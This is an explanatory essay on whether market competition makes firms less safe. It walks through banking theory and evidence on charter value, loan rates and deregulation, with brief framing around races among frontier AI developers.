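# Does competition erode safety? Evidence from banking, airlines, hospitals and other industries, and what it implies for frontier AI developers

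## What would it mean for competition to erode safety?

Economists, regulators and courts have long disagreed about whether competition makes firms more or less careful. One side argues that a firm fighting to survive cuts spending where customers will not notice, such as on maintenance, testing and training. The other side argues that customers leave a firm that harms them, so a firm with rivals has more reason to take care than a monopolist does.

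Both positions appeared in a 1978 U.S. Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its 69,000 members to compete on price for contracts. It argued that engineers under pressure to bid low would do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court struck down the ban. It acknowledged "some risk" that competition would lead some suppliers to sell a defective product, but held that U.S. antitrust law rests on a judgment that competition brings "not only lower prices but also better goods and services". Anyone who thought an industry needed an exemption had to ask Congress. The trial court had made no finding on whether price competition had led to worse engineering, because the answer was legally irrelevant.

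The dispute now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and a smaller share into safety, as more firms enter the market. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given developers strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Merging developers or letting them agree on limits might help if competition lowers safety, but would otherwise only protect the companies already in the lead. Several competition authorities have published reports on the AI market, but none has systematically examined how competition and safety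 interact, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026).

### Measuring competition

Competition is a process of rivalry whose strength can't be observed directly, so economists use proxies. The simplest is the number of firms. Another is market concentration, the extent to which a few firms make most of the sales. It is usually measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares, which is close to zero when there are many small firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US agencies' merger guidance, treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms is over that threshold, at 2,000, while a market of six is under it, at 1,667. A third measure is the markup, the price divided by the cost of supplying one more unit, which equals 1 under perfect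 competition. The fourth is ease of entry, since the threat of a newcomer can restrain firms that have few rivals today.

These measures can give opposite results, as they do for two invented ferry crossings. On the eastern crossing, one large company carries 75 percent of the passengers and five small ones carry 5 percent each. All six paid off their old boats long ago, and they charge a fare of $11 when one more passenger costs them $10. They hold every berth in the harbour, so a seventh company cannot start. On the western crossing, three companies with new boats carry a third of the passengers each. One more passenger also costs them $10, but they charge $15 because the fare must cover the purchase of the boats as well. Anyone may rent a berth there.

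| Measure | Eastern crossing | Western crossing | Which looks more competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 6 | 3 | East |
| HHI | 75² + 5 × 5² = 5,750 | 3 × 33.3² ≈ 3,333 | West |
| Markup | 1.10 | 1.50 | East |
| Entry | Closed | Open | West |

The same confusion arises in real markets. In *How to measure competition*, published in Works in Progress, the economist Brian Albrecht points out that concentration often rises because better firms win customers from worse ones, and that a high markup can be the reward for an expensive investment, as with a new drug. Measured concentration also depends on where the market's boundaries are drawn. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of an industry with ten local markets, each with its own monopolist. The three largest firms hold only 30 percent of the industry, which looks competitive, but no customer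 has a choice. In American retail, according to Albrecht, concentration more than tripled nationally between 1992 and 2012 but rose by only about a third locally, because the big chains were opening stores in places previously served by a few small shops.

One response is to combine measures of competition, as *A taxonomy of industry competition* (Abele, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) does by ranking 127 European industries on eight indicators. Industries with strong competition tended to rank as competitive on all eight, while the indicators diverged more for the rest. Most studies of safety use only one or two measures, so a finding that "competition" raised or lowered risk is a finding about, for example, market concentration (the HHI) or the opening of a market to new firms. Two studies of the same industry can reach different results simply because they measure competition differently.

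### Safe for whom?

"Safety" can also refer to the safety of a firm's customers, of the firm itself, or of outsiders. For a ferry company, the corresponding dangers are injuring passengers, going bankrupt, and hitting fishing boats. A company that borrows heavily to buy excellent boats protects its passengers but makes itself more likely to go bankrupt. Research on banks mostly concerns the firm's survival, while research on airlines and hospitals mostly concerns customers. Many of the harms that people fear from advanced AI would fall on outsiders.

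Customers can protect themselves to the extent that they can recognize the danger. OpenAI's *Cooperation on safety* gives the example of a car without working brakes, which people would not pay much for. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), if buyers have accurate information and prefer safer products, they refuse dangerous ones or pay less for them, and the firm loses money. But an airline passenger cannot judge the software that helps fly the aircraft, and the buyer of a complex AI system is in much the same position.

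People outside a transaction have no such leverage, because they buy nothing. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on them an externality. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that lets someone make fake intimate images of another person, who is harmed despite being neither the seller nor the user.

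An externality weakens a company's reason to take precautions. Suppose one western ferry company has a 1 percent chance each year of a fuel spill that would cost the fishing villages $10 million, and extra maintenance at $50,000 a year would remove the danger. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the maintenance is worth its price to the region. But if the villages cannot make the company pay for a spill, the maintenance is worth nothing to the owners.

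Even if the law requires the company to pay in full, its owners have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they invested. If they invested $2 million, a spill bankrupts the company, they lose that $2 million, and the villages bear the other $8 million. The owners' expected loss is $20,000 a year, so they still save money by skipping the maintenance.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found evidence of this incentive in American industry. They studied a Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up the toxic sites of an insolvent subsidiary. Over the next five years, the affected plants released 5–9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than comparable plants. They also made 15–17 percent fewer changes to their production process to reduce pollution, while their output did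 not measurably change. The increase in waste was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the limit on liability is most likely to matter.

A ferry company with no rivals and the same $2 million at stake would skip the maintenance too. Competition matters when it changes the figures, for instance by reducing what the owners stand to lose, or by using up the spare profit that a conscientious owner might have spent on the maintenance anyway.

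### How rivalry could change safety

The evidence from banking, airlines, hospitals and other industries bears on six mechanisms:

- When rivals eat into a company's future profits, its owners have less to lose if it fails and so less reason to avoid a gamble (in banking, the present value of those profits is called charter value).
- When rivals push fares down, a company may no longer have the money for maintenance and training.
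- When passengers can tell a safe boat from a dangerous one, they move to the safe one, and rivalry raises safety.
- When boat owners choose and pay their own inspector, they can take their business to the one who passes the most boats, and rivalry among inspectors lowers the standard.
- When the first company to open a new crossing wins most of the passengers, this first-arrival prize gives each company a reason to sail before it has finished its tests.
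- When the damage falls on fishing villages, no passenger leaves on account of it, and a company that saves on prevention can undercut one that does not.

Only the third mechanism clearly favours competition, but the list doesn't show how strong each one is, and several can operate in one market. Much depends on what firms are free to compete on. If a regulator fixes the fare above the cost of carrying a passenger, a ferry company can attract people only with a better service. *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?* (Gaynor, 2006) concludes that theory clearly predicts competition will raise quality in that case. When firms set both price and quality, theory gives no general answer, because a company may attract more passengers by lowering its fare than by employing a more careful crew.

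Competition can affect safety differently even among firms in the same supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several competing firms that build products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its own safety work. A forum essay, *Don't rely on a race to the top*, distinguishes pressure to be safer from an assurance that nobody acts unsafely. Customers angry about a fault can force AI companies to fix it, but one careless company can still cause widespread harm, however careful the others are.

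### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The obvious way to test this is to compare a market before and after competition increased. Suppose a single company controlled the western harbour until 2010, when a court ruled in a dispute over leases that anyone may rent a berth. Two rivals then entered, and serious accidents fell from 10 per million crossings in the years before the ruling to 6 in the years after. Competition appears to have made the crossing safer.

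But radar became cheaper over those years and weather forecasts improved. On the eastern crossing, where nothing about competition changed, accidents fell from 12 to 5. Had the western crossing improved by as much as the eastern one, it would have ended with 3 accidents per million crossings, and it had 6. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(6 − 10) − (5 − 12) = −4 + 7 = +3

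On this estimate, competition added 3 accidents per million crossings. The crossing still became safer over time, so the before-and-after comparison made it look as if competition had reduced accidents.

The estimate is reliable only if the two crossings would have improved by the same amount without the ruling. Researchers usually check whether the two followed similar trends in the years before the change. They also look for a natural experiment, a change that altered competition in some places and not in others for reasons unrelated to safety. A ruling about leases qualifies, but a minister's decision to open the western harbour because its monopolist kept having accidents would not, since the accidents would have caused the competition. The comparison also fails if the change affects safety on the eastern crossing, as it would if the western companies sold their worst boats to operators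 there.

*Bestfoods* suited this method because American appeals courts had previously disagreed about when parent companies were liable. Courts in some regions already protected parent companies, so the ruling changed little there. Courts in other regions had held them liable on broader grounds, and the ruling removed that liability. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions, and narrowed the comparison to plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

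Often no court ruling or new law changes the level of competition, so researchers have to compare markets as they find them, which risks a different error. Suppose the large eastern company won its 75 percent because it is well run, and good management also keeps its accidents down. Someone who compared many such crossings would find fewer accidents where concentration is high and might conclude that competition is dangerous, when good management had produced both the concentration and the safety. Gaynor describes this problem for hospitals, since a low-cost hospital is likely to have both a large market share and high quality.

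An instrumental variable can avoid this problem. The researcher looks for something that changes the amount of competition and has no other connection with safety. Distance can work, because people tend to use the nearest harbour. The researcher uses only distances to predict how many passengers each company would carry, computes the market concentration implied by those predicted shares, and tests whether accidents vary with it. Good management raises a company's actual share but not its predicted share. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan used this approach to study heart attack patients in American hospitals.

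The weak point is the requirement that the instrument have no other connection to accidents. If harbours lie close together mainly where the water is calm, crossings with more competition will have fewer accidents even if competition has no effect. No statistical test can fully rule that out, so the reader has to judge whether the argument for the instrument is believable. The choice of instrument can matter a good deal. Gaynor discusses a second hospital study, with a similar but not identical instrument, that found the opposite result for the same kind of patients, and names the difference in instruments as one possible reason.

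## Why would a bank with more to lose take fewer risks?

The idea that valuable future profits make a firm careful comes mainly from research on banks. A bank takes deposits, lends the money at a higher rate and keeps the difference. If its loans do well, the owners keep what remains after repaying depositors. If the loans do badly enough, the bank fails, and limited liability leaves depositors or the government with most of the loss. The owners can therefore profit from risky loans that lose money on average.

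### Deposit insurance and the charter

Savers in an uninsured bank have a reason to watch how it lends, and they can withdraw their money or demand a higher interest rate if it seems reckless. Deposit insurance removes that reason by guaranteeing that savers will get their money back if the bank fails. Insured savers can choose the bank that pays the most interest, so a reckless bank pays no more for its deposits than a careful one. If the insurer charges every bank the same rate, a reckless bank pays no more for the insurance either. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that such a system creates moral hazard, the temptation to take risks whose losses fall on someone else, and is not viable without regulation.

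The economist Robert Merton compared deposit insurance to a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. When a bank fails, its owners in effect sell its assets to the insurer for the amount the bank owes depositors. A put option is worth more when the value of the assets varies more, so the comparison suggested that a bank should take as much risk as regulators allow.

In *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, Marcus (1984) objected that an insolvent bank also loses its charter, the licence to operate. When the law keeps newcomers out, a charter can be very profitable for decades, so owners may go to great lengths to avoid failure. Marcus argued that owners may do best with either extreme caution or extreme risk-taking, and that risk-taking is more often the better choice as the charter loses value. Deregulation was then making it easier to open a bank, and Marcus warned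 that insolvencies could rise unless other policies offset the effect. Keeley later tested this charter-value hypothesis on American banks in the 1980s and found support for it.

The theory does not depend on deposit insurance, though insurance makes the problem easy to see. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, reached the same qualitative results for a country without deposit insurance. They also doubted that any country lacks at least implicit insurance, since governments tend to rescue depositors in a crisis.

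### When gambling pays

Hellmann and colleagues model the choice as a repeated game. In each period a bank offers savers an interest rate and then invests their money in either a prudent asset or a gamble. The gamble pays more if it succeeds but less on average. Outsiders cannot see which one the bank chose. At the end of the period a regulator inspects the bank and closes it if it cannot repay its depositors in full.

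By gambling, the owners expect a higher profit this period, but they risk losing the profits of all later periods. They stay prudent if

one-period gain from gambling ≤ (1 − θ)δV

Here θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, so 1 − θ is the chance that the bank fails. V is the charter value, the present value of a prudent bank's profits. The discount factor δ is the value today of one dollar of profit a period from now. It appears because the bank, if it fails, loses only the profits from the next period onwards.

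Suppose a bank holds 100 of deposits and no money of its own. Prudent assets return 108. The gamble returns 115 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The discount factor δ is 0.95. If the bank pays depositors 3 percent, it earns 108 − 103 = 5 by being prudent. If it gambles, it earns 115 − 103 = 12 when the gamble succeeds, which is 10.8 on average, or 5.8 more than prudence in that period. A prudent bank that earns 5 every year has a charter worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 100, so the expected loss of charter value from gambling is 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = 9.5. The bank stays prudent because this loss exceeds the 5.8 gain.

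| Deposit rate | Prudent profit | Expected profit from gambling | Gain from gambling | Charter value | Expected loss of charter value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 100 | 9.5 | Prudent |
| 4.85% | 3.15 | 9.135 | 5.985 | 63 | 5.985 | Indifferent |
| 6% | 2 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 40 | 3.8 | Gamble |

At every deposit rate, the gamble returns 103.5 on average, 4.5 less than the prudent assets. The owners gain from it only because the insurer repays all the depositors if it fails, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. At a 3 percent deposit rate, this costs the insurer 10.3 on average, of which 5.8 goes to the owners and 4.5 is lost to the gamble's lower return.

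Competition encourages gambling almost entirely by reducing the value of the bank's charter. As the deposit rate rises from 3 to 6 percent, the gain from gambling rises by only 0.3, while the expected loss of charter value falls by 5.7. At a deposit rate of r percent, the gain is 5.5 + 0.1r and the expected loss is 15.2 − 1.9r, so the two are equal at 4.85 percent.

Competition raises deposit rates because savers move more readily to a better offer. A bank with 100 of deposits that raises its rate by one percentage point pays an extra 1 on those deposits and earns its margin on any new ones. If the increase would attract 20 of new deposits, the bank stops at 3 percent, where a 5 percent margin on those 20 brings in the 1 that the increase costs. If it would attract 50, the bank stops at 6 percent, where a 2 percent margin brings in the same amount. Under perfect competition, the rate approaches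 8 percent and the margin approaches zero, so the charter becomes worthless and the bank gambles.

The owners must also care about the future. If δ is 0.8 instead of 0.95, the charter at a 3 percent deposit rate is worth only 25 and the expected loss is 2, so the bank gambles. Owners this impatient would gamble even if they paid depositors nothing.

A charter also restrains only owners who expect to lose it if their bets fail. Regulators have sometimes let insolvent banks stay open, which gives the owners every reason to bet on a recovery. Hellmann and colleagues assume a regulator who never lets this happen. They cite research attributing part of the sharp rise in American interest rates in the 1980s to insolvent savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, that offered high rates to attract deposits. The savings and loan crisis cost an estimated $180 billion. The inequality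 isn't specific to banking and could in principle describe an airline or an AI developer that would lose years of profit after a disaster.

### Capital requirements and deposit-rate ceilings

Regulators in most countries rely on capital requirements, which make owners put some of their own money into the bank's investments. Suppose the bank in the example must add 10 of capital to its 100 of deposits. On that 10, the prudent asset returns 10.8 on average and the gamble 10.35. The owners bear the difference, so their gain from gambling falls by 0.45. Hellmann and colleagues call this the capital-at-risk effect.

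Capital is expensive, however, because shareholders usually require a higher return than the bank can earn by investing their money prudently. If they require 9 percent and the prudent asset returns 8, the bank's yearly profit falls by 0.1 and its charter value by 2. The expected loss of charter value from gambling then falls by 0.19, less than the 0.45 reduction in the gain from gambling, so the requirement discourages gambling and the bank now stays prudent up to a deposit rate of 4.98 percent. If shareholders require 12 percent, the yearly profit falls by 0.4, the charter value by 8 and the expected loss by 0.76. Because 0.76 is more than 0.45, the requirement makes the bank less prudent, and it now starts to gamble at a deposit rate of about 4.7 percent. This happens when owners are patient, because they put more weight on the future profits that the requirement reduces.

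The calculation so far holds deposits fixed at 100, but a bank that plans to gamble can also outbid its rivals for deposits. Suppose every bank pays 4 percent, and a bank would attract 25 more in deposits for each percentage point it offers above that. With deposits of 100, the gain from gambling is 5.9 and the expected loss is 7.6, so the bank does better by staying prudent. But a gambling bank can offer 7.5 percent, take in deposits of 187.5 and expect a profit of about 12.7. That is 8.7 more than the prudent profit of 4, which exceeds the expected loss of 7.6, so the bank now does better by gambling.

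A large enough capital requirement would prevent this, but it has to be larger than the simple condition implies. When a regulator imposes it on every bank at once, banks compete for scarce capital and push up its price, which lowers charter values further. Hellmann and colleagues argue that capital requirements work partly by making banks unwilling to pay high deposit rates, and that a regulator could limit those rates directly. A ceiling of 4.85 percent would keep the bank in the first example prudent without any capital. Hellmann and colleagues also prove that any policy relying on capital requirements alone can be replaced by one with less capital and a ceiling on deposit rates, under which savers earn the same and banks earn higher profits.

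Such a ceiling can deter gambling without affecting prudent banks. In the example where banks pay 4 percent, a limit of 4.8 percent would leave that rate unchanged. But a gambling bank could attract only 120 of deposits and expect a profit of 11.0. It would gain 7.0 by gambling instead of being prudent, which is less than the expected loss of 7.6.

The United States' ceiling on deposit rates, Regulation Q, had practical problems. Banks could not compete on interest, so they gave away toasters and opened extra branches, which used up some of the profit that the ceiling was protecting. After the 1973 oil shock, inflation rose above the ceiling, so savers lost money in real terms and moved to other investments. Hellmann and colleagues propose tying the ceiling to the yield on government debt so that it moves with inflation. They also consider limiting how fast a bank may grow, and limiting the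 number of banks, which would raise charter values but leave each bank free to outbid the others for deposits.

Later researchers disagree about how much the cost of capital matters. According to a Tinbergen Institute summary, a 2017 paper by Robin Döttling finds that strict capital requirements erode charter value when banks cannot pass on their cost, and may therefore need to be weaker when interest rates are near zero. Xavier Vives would instead tighten capital requirements as competition intensifies, according to a summary by IESE Business School.

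*Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry* (Corbae and Levine, 2019) also supports tighter requirements. Its model, in which a bank's managers may care less about the future than its shareholders do, agrees with the competition-fragility view that more competition makes banks more likely to fail. But stricter limits on borrowing and better control of managers can offset the danger. The borrowing limits work best when managers share the shareholders' long-term interests, because otherwise the people choosing the risks don't have money at stake.

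### When borrowers choose the risk

In all these models, the bank decides how risky its assets are. But the owner of a business that borrows from the bank may take risks the bank cannot observe. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argued that this can reverse the result. They added competition for loans to Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale's model of competition for deposits. In the extended model, more competition made banks less likely to fail, which is the competition-stability view.

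*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) models how a borrower chooses a project. A project pays S if it succeeds, which happens with probability p(S), and projects with a higher S are less likely to succeed. The borrower repays the bank R only if the project succeeds, so it chooses S to maximise p(S)(S − R). Raising R reduces the borrower's profit from a success by a larger proportion when S is low than when S is high, so it pushes the borrower towards riskier projects.

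Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one pays 157 with probability 0.98, and the risky one pays 159 with probability 0.94. At a loan rate of 8 percent, the business expects to keep 0.98 × 49 = 48.0 from the safe project after repaying the loan and 0.94 × 51 = 47.9 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. At 15 percent, it expects 41.2 from the safe project and 41.4 from the risky one, so it switches. A bank with few rivals can charge the higher rate, which raises the chance of default from 2 to 6 percent.

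In a later model by Boyd and colleagues, banks can hold safe government bonds as well as loans. A bank with very few competitors may then put all its deposits into bonds. The interest rate it would want to charge on loans would make borrowers so reckless that lending would endanger the profits it earns from cheap deposits. Such a bank cannot fail, but it provides no credit to businesses that need it. Once there are enough banks, more competition makes failure less likely in this model too.

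The right policy could depend heavily on which theory is correct. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003), an earlier version of the 2005 paper, De Nicolo and Boyd complained that the older theory had led regulators to respond to banking instability by encouraging anti-competitive mergers. If borrowers' choices matter most, those mergers would have made banks riskier.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) accepted that lower loan rates make borrowers more careful, but added that lower rates also reduce the bank's income from borrowers who repay, which covers its losses on those who default. In reality, some businesses fail while others do well, but Boyd and de Nicoló's model assumes that all loans succeed or fail together, so a bank in trouble has no such income.

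Suppose a bank with no capital pays depositors 3 percent, lends to many such businesses and recovers nothing from those that default. At a loan rate of 8 percent, it can repay its depositors if up to 4.6 percent of its loans default, because the other 95.4 percent bring in 108 for every 100 lent. The last column compares that limit with the average default rate.

| Loan rate | Project that borrowers choose | Average default rate | Default rate at which the bank fails | Ratio |
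|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Risky | 6% | 10.4% | 1.7 |
| 8% | Safe | 2% | 4.6% | 2.3 |
| 6% | Safe | 2% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 4% | Safe | 2% | 1.0% | 0.5 |

When competition lowers the loan rate from 15 to 8 percent, both the borrowers and the bank become much safer. A further fall to 6 percent doesn't change the borrowers' risk, but it leaves the bank with less income to cover loan losses. At 4 percent, the bank fails even in an average year. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that this U-shaped relation, in which competition first reduces the risk of bank failure and then increases it, generally holds in their model.

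Banks also affect the risk of a loan, because they decide whom to lend to and how closely to supervise borrowers. A 2010 paper by the economist Wolf Wagner showed that Boyd and de Nicoló's result may reverse when this is taken into account. The disagreement is partly about how much borrowers and banks can each affect the risk, which probably differs between a small firm with one local bank and a large firm that publishes audited accounts.

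### More cautious, but more likely to fail

A banker might expect thin margins to make banks more cautious, contrary to the charter-value hypothesis. *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping, 2014) presents a model in which competition can make banks more cautious and still make them fail more often. The final version was published in 2019 as *Competition and risk taking in banking*.

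In Hellmann and colleagues' model, the gamble either pays off or loses everything, so the deposit rate has no direct effect on the chance of failure. Arping's model lets the bank's return take any value within a range. A bank that owes its depositors more will then fail in some situations that it would otherwise have survived, even if it makes the same loans. The bank can reduce this danger by monitoring its loans more carefully, but monitoring takes effort.

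Suppose a bank's risky loans return anything between 0 and 200, with every value equally likely, and it needs 20 from them to finish repaying its depositors. It fails 10 percent of the time. Careful monitoring would raise the top of the range to 220 and reduce the chance of failure to 9.1 percent, an improvement of 0.9 percentage points. If competition raises deposit rates so that the bank needs 24, it fails 12 percent of the time without careful monitoring and 10.9 percent with it, an improvement of 1.1 points. Because monitoring now reduces the chance of failure by more, a bank that did not monitor carefully before may start. But it would still fail more often than the 10 percent of the time it did before deposit rates rose.

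Competition also pushes the bank towards less care in two other ways. It lowers the value of the charter, as Marcus and Keeley argued. It also raises payments to depositors, so the owners keep less of the benefit from safer loans and more goes to whoever would have borne the loss. The overall effect on caution is therefore ambiguous. Arping shows that competition makes a bank more careful if it has little debt relative to its own capital, while a weaker bank may take more risk. In either case the bank becomes more likely to fail, because any extra care is a response to that danger and never fully removes it.

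Competition also changes how much capital banks choose to hold. In Arping's model, a very profitable bank holds more capital than regulators require, to protect its charter, while a bank with poor prospects holds only the minimum. A high enough requirement can change this, because owners with a lot of capital in the bank have more to protect and may want to add to it.

Arping's result implies that tests of these theories need to measure the risk of banks' loans separately from their risk of failure. Competition can lead banks to make safer loans and still make them more likely to fail, so a regulator who looks only at the loans may wrongly conclude that the banks are safer. A low failure rate does not prove that banks are lending carefully, because a bank with large profits can survive careless lending.

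### Why the sign depends on the model

Allen and Gale (2004), in *Competition and Financial Stability*, worked through a variety of models and found that greater competition can make banks less stable but in some cases makes them more stable. Results can differ without any mistake in the mathematics because the models make different assumptions. The charter-value models assume that banks choose the risk and that competition raises the interest they pay on deposits, while Boyd and de Nicoló assume that borrowers choose the risk and that competition lowers the interest they pay on loans. Income from good loans can protect a bank, but how much depends on whether loans tend to fail together.

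These facts vary between banks and borrowers, so the same reform could have different effects in different places. A law that lets new banks bid for savings in a town where one bank already makes most of the loans mainly affects deposit rates, so the charter-value models are a better guide. If the law instead brings in lenders who raise their money elsewhere, it mainly affects loan rates, and the borrowers' response and the bank's lost income matter more. If the relation between competition and risk is U-shaped, a new competitor could also make banks safer where there had been a monopoly and more fragile where there were already many banks.

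Allen and Gale also questioned whether regulators should aim for as few bank failures as possible. They found that when the market has other imperfections, a concentrated industry may be better for society than a perfectly competitive one, but perfect stability may be undesirable. Banks that never fail may be refusing loans to businesses that are worth the risk, like the bank in Boyd and colleagues' model that buys only government bonds.

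## Did banks take more risk when competition increased?

Bank failures in the United States rose sharply in the 1980s, as states and Congress removed rules that had protected banks from rivals. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Akins, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites official figures showing that 228 banks failed between 1945 and 1982, and 1,143 between 1983 and 1990. The rise fits the charter-value hypothesis, but competition was only one of several possible causes, and economists have spent more than thirty years trying to separate it from the others. Most of the studies that best isolate the effect of competition find that it made American banks riskier. Some careful studies find the opposite, and the average effect across the whole literature is close to zero.

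### Charter values in the 1980s

Charter value does not appear in a bank's accounts, so Keeley measured it with Tobin's q, the market value of a bank's assets divided by their book value. A profitable charter raises q because investors pay for future profits as well as existing loans. Banks with a lower q had less capital, at market prices, per dollar of assets. They also paid higher interest rates on large certificates of deposit, which deposit insurance does not fully cover.

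Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, explains why q can mislead. A bank's market value includes the value of deposit insurance to its owners, which rises with risk. Suppose two banks each have book assets of 100. One has a charter worth 5 and lends so safely that the insurance is worth nothing to its owners. The other has a charter worth 1 and takes risks that make the insurance worth 4. Both have a q of 1.05, although the second has much less reason to be careful. Bad luck can also create a link between q and risk. When borrowers default for reasons outside the bank's control, its q falls and its measured risk rises, even if charter value has no effect on the bank's decisions.

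Other shocks also hit banks in the 1980s. Interest rates rose sharply early in the decade, which ruined many mortgage lenders that had made long-term loans at fixed rates. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a tax reform in the same year made property a less attractive investment. Any of these could have reduced charter values and caused failures even if competition had not increased. Later tests of Keeley's hypothesis gave mixed results, according to Gan. Some confirmed it, the results of others depended on the years chosen, and one found that well-capitalised banks did not behave as the theory predicts.

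### Texas after the property crash

Gan used one of these shocks as a natural experiment. When oil prices collapsed, employment in the Texas oil industry fell by 44 percent, and by the end of 1987 house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. The crash wiped out the profits of the state's savings and loan associations (thrifts). Marcus's theory predicts that owners in this position will take very little risk if they expect good profits later, and a lot if they do not. Charter value should therefore affect risk more strongly after the crash than before it. Unlike a comparison of thrifts at a single date, a test for that change cancels out errors that are the same size in both periods.

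Gan measured a thrift's risk by its direct investment in property development, which was much riskier than ordinary mortgage lending, and by its use of brokered deposits. Brokers collect these deposits from savers across the country and place them in large bundles with institutions that pay high interest. A thrift that wanted to grow quickly and gamble could use them to outbid its rivals for money, as in Hellmann and colleagues' model.

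| Average share of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Other states, 1984 | Other states, 1987 | Extra increase in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 1.23 points |
| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% | 3.98 points |

Texan thrifts also became less alike, as the theory predicts. In 1984, the gap in brokered deposits between thrifts at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 12 percent of assets. By 1987 it was 24 percent, while the gap in the rest of the country had not changed.

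These figures show only the effect of the crash. To link risk-taking to competition, Gan counted the thrifts in each town. Gan estimated that in 1984 an urban thrift with one local rival earned about 0.7 percentage points less on its assets than a thrift with none. The average return that year was only 0.22 percent. Thrifts with lower predicted profits then took more risk in the crash. For each percentage point by which a thrift's predicted return was lower, the share of its assets in direct property investment rose by about 0.6 points more than it would have in calmer years. Together, the two estimates imply that one more rival added about 0.4 points to this share, which averaged 2.7 percent among urban thrifts in 1987. The true exposure was larger, because thrifts typically put a token sum into a development and then lent it far more.

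The result for brokered deposits is only marginally significant. Charter value also did not predict which thrifts failed, probably because regulators allowed some insolvent ones to stay open. Supervision in Texas was unusually poor. In 1983 the federal regulator's regional office moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost a quarter of its staff, and most thrifts had no examination between then and 1985. Gan's results therefore describe how lenders with little to lose behave under very weak supervision.

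### Opening the state borders

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. From 1982 they began to let them in through a series of laws and agreements, and a federal law, the Riegle-Neal Act, ended the remaining restrictions in 1995. Because each state opened to different partners in different years, researchers can compare banks that faced new rivals with banks that did not yet.

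Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, improved on this comparison by accounting for distance. Banks tend to expand into places near their headquarters, so when California admitted banks from Arizona in 1987, a bank in San Diego faced a greater threat of competition than one in San Francisco. For each state whose banks could enter, Jiang and colleagues gave the local bank a score of one divided by the logarithm of its distance from that state. A bank 350 miles from Arizona's capital would score 0.171 for Arizona's entry, and one 750 miles away would score 0.151. They then added up each bank's scores across those states.

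This let them compare banks in the same state and year. A collapse in oil prices or a change in state law affects both the San Diego bank and the San Francisco bank, so it cannot explain a difference between them unless it affects one more than the other. The sample contained 446 bank holding companies (firms that own one or more banks) from 1987 to 1995.

Jiang and colleagues found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to new rivals raised the volatility of a bank's share price by 48 percent, and raised the average loss on its worst trading days by a similar proportion. Thinner margins also make shares more volatile, so this doesn't prove that banks chose riskier business. But the estimated volatility of the banks' assets rose too. Charter values and profits fell, and banks lent more to customers they did not know and earned a larger share of their income from activities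 other than lending.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two cruder measures of competition: market concentration in each state and the year the state first admitted any outside bank. Neither had a significant effect on risk. The same banks in the same years seem to respond strongly to competition or not at all, depending on how researchers measure competition.

### Rivals coming in, banks going out

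An agreement between two states exposes a bank to rivals from the other state and also lets it expand there, where it may find new profits and spread its risks. The San Diego bank is closer to both Arizona's banks and its customers, so weighting by distance does not separate the effect of competition from the effect of expansion.

Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019), in *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking*, used one-sided agreements to separate new competition from new opportunities. In 1991, Colorado admitted banks from every other state, while its own banks could enter only five. For each state and year, they took the number of states whose banks could come in and subtracted the number that local banks could enter. For Colorado, the difference was 49 − 5 = 44, so its banks faced much new competition with few new opportunities.

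Each additional state on this balance raised the volatility of a bank's return on equity by 2.2 percent and of its return on assets by 1.4 percent. Loan losses also rose. If the effects added up, Colorado's balance of 44 would have nearly doubled the volatility of its banks' return on equity. This figure extrapolates far beyond the estimated effect of one additional state, but it suggests that the effect was not trivial.

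However, banks did not fail more often. Bisetti and colleagues suggest that other banks bought the weak ones before they failed, and they did find that banks facing more net competition were more likely to be taken over. They also warn against using failures to measure risk-taking, because competition can make even a cautious bank more likely to fail, as in Arping's model.

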